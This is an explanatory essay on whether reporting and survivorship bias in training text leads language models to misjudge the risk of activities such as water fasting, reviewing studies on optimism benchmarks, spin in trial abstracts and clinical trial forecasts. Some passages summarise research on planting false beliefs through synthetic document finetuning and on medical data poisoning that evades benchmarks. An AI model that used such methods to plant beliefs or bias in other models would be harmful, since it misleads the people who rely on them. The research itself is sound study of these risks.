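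Writers usually know what colour a thing tends to be, but they often don't know how risky an activity is. Someone who writes "green banana" knows that bananas are usually yellow and may show it in other sentences, for example by calling the green ones unripe. A model could learn the usual colour from such sentences, even though a simple count of colour words would be misleading. Someone who writes a cheerful diary about a ten-day fast usually has no idea how many other people fasted, got hurt and wrote nothing. Even a larger model can't extract a rate that none of the writers knew, unless someone else measured it.

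Adding images to the training data is another remedy for colour, but it would not obviously work for risk. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. After brief additional training on the colour task, its predictions for new objects correlated at 0.64 with people's judgements, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for the best text-only models. Photographs show that bananas are yellow even if nobody mentions it. But people choose which fasts to photograph much as they choose which to write about, so photographs could have the same gap as the text.

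People who depend on text and conversation can have the same problem. Kauf and colleagues cite research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the poor colour information in sighted people's language.

### Likely and unlikely events

Harm is an event rather than a property of an object, so Kauf and colleagues' sentence pairs, which describe events, are more relevant here than evidence about the properties of bananas. When one sentence in a pair was impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher, their best model gave the possible version the higher probability 97% of the time. When one was only less likely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, the model favored the likelier version 84% of the time. The other four models scored between 74% and 78% on this second kind of pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters scored 100% on the first kind and 95% on the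 second.

The researchers suggest reporting bias as one explanation. If unusual events are overrepresented in text and impossible events hardly appear, a model could easily learn that laptops don't buy things and still struggle to learn who usually tutors whom. The study didn't test this by counting such events in a corpus. Another possible explanation is that impossible sentences often break a simple rule about the verb, such as that only a living thing can buy something.

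If reporting bias is the right explanation, models would give unusual outcomes too much probability. They would then overestimate the danger of an activity that rarely ends badly, such as a single paraglider flight. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from Shwartz and Choi's 2020 study, in which small models overestimated rare events and actions. Both findings make it plausible that distorted frequencies in text can distort a model's expectations, but neither supports the idea that models learn to ignore danger.

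Larger models again did better in a further comparison of seven models, with accuracy on the likely and unlikely pairs rising steadily with size, although the largest, with 30 billion parameters, was still less accurate than the human raters. The models were also still sensitive to wording. People gave nearly the same ratings to a sentence and to a version in synonyms (a correlation of 0.90), while the models' correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. A model could therefore give quite different chances of harm for "fasting" and "not eating", and a researcher who tried only one wording might mistake an effect of the wording for a belief about the risk.

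### Newer models

Current models are far more capable than those in the colour studies and would probably get typical colours right easily. Recent research has examined subtler questions about frequency, mostly using small open models.

*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined how often four Llama and Qwen models named a biased colour when describing their own internal representations. In all four, a larger imbalance in training frequency predicted more of these errors, with the odds of a biased answer 5.7 to 9.3 times as high for each standard deviation. But the imbalance alone was a poor guide to individual answers. Choosing between a biased and an unbiased answer on that basis would identify the biased one only about 60% of the time. The test also differs from the earlier colour studies because it concerns how models describe their internal states rather than what they say about objects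 such as bananas.

Frequency can also affect reasoning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Models tended to answer correctly when a pair of sentences fitted a common pattern in word frequencies, and made more mistakes when researchers weakened or reversed the pattern. More training on this kind of task made them rely on the pattern more.

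*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) put 4,442 opinion questions, in several wordings, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The developers of Olmo 3 filtered web pages with a classifier based partly on popular Reddit answers. The paper calls a favoured answer "deep" if the model keeps giving it when the wording changes, and "shallow" if the answer depends on the wording. Most deep biases were already present in the base model, while shallow ones grew during post-training. Further training reduced deep biases by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for shallow ones.

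These were opinion questions with many acceptable answers, so they don't measure errors about rates. But if a model's optimism about fasting came from its main training text, that optimism might behave like a deep bias, which rephrasing the question wouldn't remove.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) makes a claim about finance similar to the one about risky actions. Collections of financial text and data often leave out companies that failed, and the paper argues that this survivorship bias can turn into a preference within the model. It cites a finding that language models tend to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts. This fits the argument, because large companies are survivors. But people also write more about large companies, and a model might favour a familiar name without misjudging how often companies fail.

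### What happens when a model trains on popular posts?

Comparing existing models with existing text doesn't easily separate the effect of frequency from the effects of everything else in the corpus. A stronger method is to change the training text and see how the model changes. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* by varying the popularity of the training text.

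They started with a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined a post's popularity as its total likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" posts had a popularity above 500 and were shorter than 30 tokens. Their control posts had a popularity of zero and were longer than 100 tokens. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. For a second comparison, they ignored popularity and used a language model to separate superficial or sensational posts from thoughtful ones.

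The researchers further trained separate copies of four existing assistants (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B) on mixtures containing 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% or 0% junk, then gave each copy a short round of instruction tuning. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on school science questions answered with written reasoning, on finding information in long texts, and on harmful requests. A higher score on harmful requests means the model complied more.

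| Share of short, popular posts | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Before this training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

More junk generally led to worse results. Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models and Qwen3 4B the least. Qwen3 4B scored 86.4 on the science questions after training only on junk and 90.3 after training only on control posts.

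The main comparison can't isolate the effect of popularity, because the popular posts were also short and the unpopular ones long. The researchers therefore tested popularity and length separately on Llama 3 8B. The next table shows how much the model's scores differed between the junk and control versions.

| What differed between the two sets | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
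|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Choosing posts by popularity alone harmed science answers slightly more than choosing them by length and popularity together. Length had a greater effect than popularity on compliance with harmful requests. Developers therefore can't assume that choosing training posts by popularity is neutral.

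The control posts were an unusual selection too, since only about 1% of posts are that long. In a further check, Llama 3 8B trained on randomly chosen tweets scored 66.8 on science questions and 76.4 on long texts. Short, popular posts lowered scores more, but much of the drop seems to come from training on tweets of any kind. The models had also finished their ordinary training before they were trained on any of this text, so the results don't show what the same posts would do when mixed into trillions of other tokens.

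None of the tests measured what a model believes about the outcomes of actions. The score for harmful requests measures whether a model follows dangerous instructions, not how likely it thinks the danger is. Most failures on science questions happened because a model answered without working through the problem, which is a change in its habits rather than its beliefs about the world. The personality tests were about how a model would behave in various situations.

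The posts give a small hint about which direction any such belief might take. A classifier rated the short, popular posts as more negative than the long, unpopular ones (average scores of 0.175 and 0.058), which fits the evidence that bad news attracts readers. The popular posts also used "I" and similar words about four times as often, so selecting them would bring in more first-person writing. But the researchers didn't record whether the events in the posts ended well or badly.

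The damage was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning with 50,000 examples instead of 5,000, and Llama 3 8B still scored 17.3 points lower on science questions than the original model. This result is relevant to the fourth link of the claim, about what survives post-training, although correcting a mistaken estimate may be easier than restoring a lost skill.

### Can a model pick up a belief that nobody states?

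Fasting diaries may describe a good mood on day four and a pleasant first meal on day eleven without ever saying that fasting is safe. These accounts can change a model's estimate of the risk only if the model learns something more general than the sentences in them.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of learning is possible in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a few core beliefs about oneself shape a person's reactions to events. They used six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, a language model wrote about 343 short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions hardly ever named the belief.

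The team trained ten open models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each set. They then tested the models on situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Some questions were about things the training hadn't covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose each belief's reply to these questions 16.7% of the time on average, the same as chance. After training, they chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

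The change also affected behaviour on other tasks. Models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to questions that both could answer correctly. The two groups did about equally well when "I don't know" wasn't an option, so the first group hadn't lost the knowledge.

This makes it more plausible that a model could learn a general lesson from accounts that never state it. But the beliefs in the study were about the self, not the results of actions. The closest test to a belief about results measured how the models expected other people to treat them. Models trained on the "unlovable" reactions expected worse treatment, but only slightly worse than what models trained on other negative beliefs expected.

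Two further results suggest that web text would have a weaker effect. First, in Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. A base model mostly reads other people's posts, which are more like Sam's thoughts. Second, mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect, and a real corpus contains many different views about fasting. Post-training on an assistant's own replies, all in one confident voice, would be closer to the conditions that produced the largest shift.

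### Teaching a model something false

Researchers have also deliberately changed models' beliefs about the outside world. In synthetic document finetuning, they use a language model to write many documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model on those documents. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) found that this usually made the trained model believe the claim, even if it was false, unless it was very implausible. The models then applied the claim in other contexts instead of only repeating sentences from the documents.

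A small amount of text can change a model's behavior. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they did as well as unaffected models on the usual medical benchmarks. Xing and colleagues cite another experiment in which tampering with 0.1% of the main training text had effects that lasted through post-training.

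These results suggest that personal accounts of risky choices can affect a model's estimates of danger even when they make up a tiny share of the corpus. If most of the training text about ten-day fasts comes from enthusiasts, trillions of tokens about other subjects won't correct for that.

But the documents in these experiments contained false statements, while a selected set of honest diaries may contain none. The experiments apply most directly when a writer turns a true personal experience, such as "I fasted for ten days and felt fine", into a false general claim, such as "Water fasting is completely safe". Advertising and enthusiastic reviews often include both. It is unknown how much of their optimism models learn from each. The answer would matter to a developer, because a fact-checker can catch the false claim but not the honest diary.

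### How a model might escape the bias

A model could get the right answer by learning real rates from the sources that publish them. If someone asks about supervised fasts, it could give the clinic's figures without relying on the diaries. The colour results are encouraging because large models correctly answered questions that simple phrase counts would have got wrong.

*Cross-Care* is less encouraging, because none of the models ranked the groups in line with the American survey figures, even though those figures were public. The wording of the test may explain part of the failure. A published rate also helps only if it fits the question, and many risky choices, such as a new stunt or an unusual diet, have no published rate.

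A model might instead learn which kinds of writer leave out failures. Ordinary training probably teaches a capable model part of what this requires, which is how each type of document tends to end. Suppose a corpus contains 980 fasting diaries, 2.7% of which end in harm, and 20 medical case reports, all of which do. A model that ignored the document type would expect harm in about 4.6% of accounts. A model that used it would expect harm in 2.7% of diaries and in every case report, and training rewards these more accurate predictions.

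Neither figure is the real rate, though. To correct the rate in the diaries, the model would need an estimate of how many harmed people stay silent, which the diaries can't provide.

A model might be able to estimate how many failures are missing from popular accounts by using subjects where the full results are also available. For example, a model trained on both Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet and trials of the diet could learn how the two differ and apply a similar correction to fasting diaries. The small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that training can produce habits of this general kind. It is not known whether models transfer a correction for missing failures from one activity to another, and people mostly fail to make such corrections.

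At least one paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), tests how language models handle selected evidence in a prompt. In its test for survivorship bias, a model has to pick good candidates from a group that also contains bad ones. The researchers ask the model to rate the importance of a characteristic that is almost equally common among good and bad candidates, and so nearly useless for telling them apart. They count it as survivorship bias if the model rates the characteristic as more important in a version of the task designed to invite this mistake than in a control version.

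A model could pass this test and still be too optimistic about fasting. The test puts all the relevant evidence in a short prompt, where a careful reader can consider which cases are missing. During training, the model processes diaries one at a time, among billions of other documents, and nothing prompts it to account for the people who didn't write one. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they trained a model on accounts selected by outcome, knew the true rate of harm, and checked whether the model's estimate allowed for the missing accounts.

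## Are current models too optimistic about outcomes?

If models learn from accounts that leave out harm, the assistants built from them might overestimate how often things go well. Researchers can test for this without seeing the training text by asking assistants for probabilities and checking whether the answers lean optimistic or pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this in *OptimismBench* with 60 short scenarios and 16 models from eight developers.

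Each scenario comes with two questions. In one scenario, a person has started exercising at home three times a week. The first two weeks have gone well, but their schedule sometimes changes. The model gives the probability, from 0 to 100, that the person will still be exercising regularly later on and, in a separate request, the probability that they won't. Neither question has a correct answer, but the two probabilities should add up to 100.

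Cho and Koshiyama score each pair with a measure they call Skew:

Skew = success − (100 − failure).

The paper takes the chance of success a model gives, subtracts the chance of success implied by its failure estimate, and averages the result over all the scenarios. It calls a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. A model that gives a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure scores 70 − (100 − 45) = +15. The paper opens with a startup that a model gives a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This example scores 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, which is pessimistic by the paper's formula, although a reader could easily take it for optimism because 15% is a low chance of failure for a startup.

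Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. The direction of the Skew stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or made the scenario about "you" or a friend.

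As a control, the researchers added 15 items that stated the rate, such as a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the rate correctly, so the average Skew was zero. The inconsistency therefore appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself. Someone who pastes the clinic's figures on supervised fasting into a chat will probably get them back unchanged, but can infer little from that about the estimate the model would give without them.

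### What a positive score means

The formula equals success + failure − 100, so a model counts as optimistic whenever its two answers add up to more than 100, even if the answer that is too high is the one about failure. For six of the models, the paper gives the average answer to each kind of question, from a smaller run. The last column of the table averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer.

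| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew | Chance of success from both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

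Haiku and Gemini Pro both gave failure a higher average probability than success, yet they count as optimistic under Skew. In the last column, Gemini Pro predicts slightly fewer successes than Sonnet, which counts as pessimistic, and all six models are within about five points of each other. A positive Skew seems to come largely from giving extra probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama notice this in GPT-5.4-mini, which they describe as inflating both answers rather than leaning towards success.

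A model with this habit would estimate a higher risk from a fast when asked how likely it is to cause harm than when asked how likely it is to go well. This is a different bias from the one in the claim about web text.

Skew also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 10% of the people who try a certain long fast are harmed, and a model puts the chance of a safe fast at 99% and the chance of harm at 1%. Its Skew is zero, although it underestimates the danger tenfold. A model that gives 85% and 10% has a Skew of −5 and looks pessimistic, although its estimate of harm is correct.

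The scenarios also have little to do with dangerous actions. They cover topics such as exams, online shops, bus routes and thesis defences, and the researchers wrote them so that a reasonable estimate would fall between 20% and 80%. Many serious harms are much rarer than that. The ten health scenarios are about keeping up habits such as stretching or drinking less soda. The equivalent question about fasting would be whether someone lasts ten days, not whether they end up in hospital. Models disagreed most on the health scenarios, with results ranging from −10.2 for Sonnet to +19.9 for GPT-5.4-mini.

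Small details in a scenario can affect a model's answer more than its general lean does. When the researchers added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to a scenario, the gap between the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, both larger than any model's Skew. If questions about fasting work the same way, mentioning three earlier fasts without trouble could considerably lower a model's estimate of the risk.

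Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0. But Skew adds two answers together, so if both fell by 3.5 points, the score would drop by about seven. And a model that followed the warning properly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, which could leave the score unchanged. The test shows that a warning changes the estimates a little, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

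### Does the lean come from the base model?

Cho and Koshiyama also gave the questions to eleven base models and their post-trained assistants.

| Model | Base model | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
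| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised the score of every Llama model. In six of the eleven pairs, the score changed sign. The researchers suggest that Llama's developers trained mainly for helpful answers while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but they didn't test this explanation.

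An assistant's optimism therefore may not come from the web. The Llama 3.2 1B assistant has a positive Skew, but its base model, which is closer to the original text, has a strongly negative one. Six base models have positive scores and five have negative ones, whereas they might all lean the same way if popular text pushed them in one direction. The four Qwen3 base models presumably learned from much the same text, yet their scores range from −12.4 to +16.1.

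Earlier research found that some languages use more positive words than others, so a model that picks up the tone of its training text might be more optimistic in those languages. Cho and Koshiyama compared 17 models in six languages and found no such pattern. The average Skew ranged from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian, and scores differed far more between models than between languages. This doesn't rule out an effect of training text, because text can use many positive words and still describe harm, and a model may apply what it learns in one language to another.

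None of this refutes the claim about risky actions, because a base model could badly underestimate the danger of fasting and still give two answers that add up to 100. Some base models also often failed to answer in the test's format. Mistral's gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two larger Llama models about 60% of the time.

An assistant's advice may not match the probabilities it gives either. In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven assistants rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven had a negative Skew on these ratings. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 on probabilities but −37.4 on recommendations, and Llama 3.3 70B scored +13.1 and −69.6. A score of −37.4 only means that GPT-5.4's two ratings added up to about 63. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution, but GPT-5.4 may have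 recommended both options only weakly.

### Missing failures in science

Scientific experiments are a better subject for testing the claim because researchers have measured how many failures are missing from the published record. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, which is called publication bias. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

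*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which show no clear effect. Even if every strong result had been published, only 60% of null results would have been, so the selection ratio of null to strong results was at most 0.6.

Chauhan is worried about "AI scientists", systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and judge the results. Their models learn from published papers and then look up more of them, so they could end up expecting too many ideas to work. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" for a field:

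gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or hold up when repeated.

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful and compares this with a project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated. The gap between the two rates is 0.56. Rougher estimates put the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

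This gap covers only published hypotheses, so it measures how many reported successes were false, not how many failures went unreported. Either problem could make a model overestimate how often experiments succeed, but only unreported failures are missing from the text, like the reviews that dieters who lost little weight never wrote.

Chauhan also argues that an AI scientist could amplify the bias in three steps, by retrieving positive papers, summarising them too confidently and then favouring confident summaries. Chauhan assumes that these steps increase the bias by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. These factors were chosen with other research in mind but not measured in any working system, so the result illustrates the argument without supporting it.

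One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little sign of it. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on the theory without making up any facts. But the failed replication became well known, so a web-trained model's training data probably includes it. Models are more likely to be misled about ideas whose failures got little attention.

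*Dead Science Walking* is a position paper and does not test any models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes a test on clinical trials, but does not run it.

There is some evidence that models overestimate the size of effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes research by Cui and colleagues, who used language models in place of human participants in dozens of published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But models often produced larger effects than people had, and produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

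A model might well behave like this if it had read few null results, but it might also do so because it gives much the same answer each time. Real participants vary a lot, which can hide a small effect. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Do models fall for favourable wording?

Publication bias also affects how researchers describe the results they do publish. In one sample of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, about 60% of the abstracts contained "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the data justify.

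In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin misleads language models. They used 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, along with neutral versions that other researchers had written for an earlier study of human experts. One original abstract concludes that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version concludes that the drug was not more effective.

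For each abstract, 22 models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was 0.71 points for the human experts and larger than that for every model.

The neutral versions sometimes include extra facts, so some of the drop in the ratings could be a reasonable response to those facts. For example, the neutral version for the breast cancer drug adds that slightly more patients died on the new drug than on the older one (35.4% against 33.5%). But the experts saw the same differences between versions and responded much less.

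Many models could spot the spin when asked. They correctly judged whether an abstract contained it 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. When Yun and colleagues told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14. So the models could often discount the wording but didn't unless prompted to. Similarly, in the tests on the colours of objects, a few examples in the prompt brought out knowledge the models already had.

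Spin also carried over when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries, and their ratings were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a trial in simple terms may therefore get an explanation that repeats the researchers' optimism.

In a further test on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, the average difference was smaller, at 1.99 points. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time and may have left some of the spin in.

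The models in this study, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, and newer ones may do better. The study also measures how models interpret text in their prompts, not what they learned in training. Training text includes many trial abstracts, and it seems plausible that a model easily swayed by an abstract in its prompt also learned to overrate treatments from the abstracts it trained on. The study did not test this, which it could have done by asking the models about the same treatments without showing them any abstract.

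### Predictions about clinical trials

Clinical trials have known outcomes, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, asked several models to classify trials as successes or failures. In a set of more than 2,000 trials, GPT-3.5 called almost every trial a success, recognising 99.8% of the successes but only 0.8% of the failures. Llama 3 recognised 9% of the failures and GPT-4 about 6%. GPT-4o recognised 15% according to the paper's table and 21% according to its text, but the researchers tested it on only about 40 trials.

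We would expect this from models trained mostly on accounts of successful trials. But a choice between two labels is a crude measure of a model's optimism. A model that gave every trial a 60% chance of success would label them all successes, even though its estimates imply that 40% would fail. Researchers need a model's probabilities to find out whether it is too optimistic.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), four much newer models estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage (Phase 3) cancer trials would run to completion. Of these trials, 75.4% did.

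| Model | Average forecast of completion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |

All four models were too pessimistic, by 4 to 10 points. They also recalled many of these trials, which complicates any test of their judgement, but their recall was too pessimistic as well. Of the trials that Claude recalled as having stopped early, 30% had actually finished. For DeepSeek, the figure was 53%. A model trained only on success stories would be more likely to be too optimistic.

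A completed trial can still show that the drug doesn't work. In Fezzi's wider collection of 434 stopped trials, sponsors cited trouble recruiting patients in 28.1% of cases, a lack of benefit in 15.7% and safety in 8.3%. The forecasts are therefore largely about whether a trial will run smoothly, and a model could forecast low completion rates while still overestimating how well new drugs work. The sample also includes only trials that posted results. If other trials stop early more often, the models' estimates might be closer to the truth for trials in general.

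*TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) tested five older models on predicting whether trials would be completed and found that they did little better than guessing. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to completed and stopped trials, was between 51% and 59%. The paper doesn't report whether the models wrongly predicted completion more often than stopping, so it isn't evidence of optimism or pessimism.

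### Estimates of harm to patients

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, studied estimates closer to those the claim is about. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, hospital discharge summaries for cancer patients and asked it to predict whether each patient would die within 90 days. About 16% of the patients died within that time.

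The model gave 69% of the patients at least an even chance of dying under one wording of the question, and 36% of them under another. Both figures are too high, because about 16% of all patients died. If the model's probabilities were right, at least half of the patients given those odds would die, so they could make up at most about a third of all patients.

So here a model clearly overestimated a harm, though the size of the error depended heavily on the wording of the question.

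Zhan and colleagues then added the discharge summaries and outcomes of five other patients to the prompt. The share of patients whom the model expected to die fell to 18%, whether the five were similar to the new patient or chosen at random. The model became slightly worse at telling which patients were in most danger, and its predictions rose and fell with the number of deaths among the examples.

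This resembles the way people in the investment experiments relied on the records they saw. If a prompt listed only five survivors because nobody had recorded the deaths, the model would presumably predict too few deaths. The experiment didn't test this directly, and it used examples in a prompt, which may affect a model differently from accounts in its training text.

The patients also hadn't chosen to take a risk. Hospitals recorded their deaths whether or not anyone wrote about them online, and the model worked from doctors' notes about seriously ill people. A model could be pessimistic about cancer patients and still be optimistic about fasting or free climbing.

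Self-managed medication abortion, in which someone takes abortion pills at home, is more like those choices. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, a review of medication advice from chatbots, cites research in which ChatGPT-3.5 exaggerated the risks despite evidence that the practice is safe when people use the pills properly. The review also describes a test of whether ChatGPT could judge the safety of non-prescription medicines and supplements for people with kidney disease. It often answered that a supplement's toxicity was unknown.

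These results come from old models and might reflect post-training that made the assistant cautious about medical questions. The abortion result could also come from the training text, since opponents of abortion have published a great deal about its dangers. Few people campaign against water fasting, so a model could exaggerate the risk of abortion pills and still underestimate the risk of a water fast.

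## How could the bias be measured directly?

A direct test of the claim requires three numbers for the same risky action: the real rate of harm, the rate of harm in the accounts a model trained on, and the model's estimate. Cho and Koshiyama's paired questions have no correct answers, and Fezzi's cancer trials have known outcomes but no count of how often text reports them. A laboratory with access to a model's training text could collect all three numbers.

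### Choosing the actions

The real rates must come from records that count everyone who took the risk, not only the people who got hurt. Clinical trials produce such records. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), which presents the TrialPanorama collection, describes a table of harms extracted from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Each row covers one kind of harm in one group of participants and gives the number affected and the number at risk. Trials of diets and supplements are the most useful, because people also try these at home and write about them. Sports bodies that count both jumps and deaths could supply rates for more dangerous activities. Injury surveillance, the routine counting of injuries by hospitals or clubs, gives a rate only if somebody also counts the people who took part.

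Trial participants are often healthier and better supervised than people at home. If the odds of harm were twice as high at home, a model that correctly estimated the risk at home would seem to overestimate the danger when compared with the trial. The question put to the model therefore has to describe the same people and supervision as the record. This is easier for registered skydives than for supervised fasts, because the skydiving record covers much the same people as the web accounts of skydiving.

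To find the rate in the corpus, researchers would search it for accounts of each action and label how each episode ended. A language model could do most of the labelling if people checked a sample. Researchers would separately count articles that state a rate, because these aren't accounts of episodes. This is possible only for models whose developers publish the training text, such as Olmo 3.

Researchers should ask the model how often harm would occur in a stated number of attempts. For example, out of 1,000 healthy adults who fast on water for ten days at home, how many will need hospital treatment within a month? Numerical answers are better than verbal ones because readers can misjudge what the words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that people tend to underestimate the probability a model assigns when it hedges with negative wording. An assistant that calls side effects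 "unlikely" may therefore reassure a reader more than its own estimate justifies, a separate problem that a test of numerical estimates would miss.

Some of a model's errors will come from a general lack of knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* found that models perform poorly on population statistics overall. The test should therefore include neutral rates, such as the share of households with a dog or the share of adults with a rare blood type. These would show whether a model overestimates all rare things, not just rare harms.

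### From three numbers to a slope

An average of the sizes of the errors would hide their direction, so the test needs signed errors, meaning the estimate minus the truth with its sign kept. Percentages are awkward for this, because the gap between 1% and 2% looks trivial although the second risk is twice the first. Log-odds work better. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the two errors are

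corpus error = log-odds of the corpus rate − log-odds of the true rate,

model error = log-odds of the model's estimate − log-odds of the true rate.

A negative error means the risk of harm is underestimated. The corpus error equals the natural logarithm of the selection ratio, because the odds of harm in the corpus are the true odds multiplied by that ratio.

In the earlier fasting example, the true rate of harm was 10% and the rate in the posts was 2.7%. Suppose a model estimates 5%. The corpus error is then about −1.39 and the model error about −0.75. Dividing the model error by the corpus error gives 0.54, so the model has repeated a little over half of the corpus's error.

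With many actions, researchers could plot the model errors against the corpus errors and fit a line:

model error = a + b × corpus error.

No published study seems to have done this for risky actions. A slope b of 1 would mean that the model reproduces the corpus's bias, and a slope of 0 that it corrects for the missing accounts. The intercept a captures any general bias unrelated to the accounts, such as an assistant's tendency to exaggerate every danger.

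A single action can't separate the slope from the intercept. The table compares two imaginary models that both estimate 5% for the fast.

| Corpus error | Model that repeats 54% of the corpus error | Model that repeats all of it and then adds 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.39 (the fast) | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.64 |
| +1.00 | +0.54 | +1.64 |

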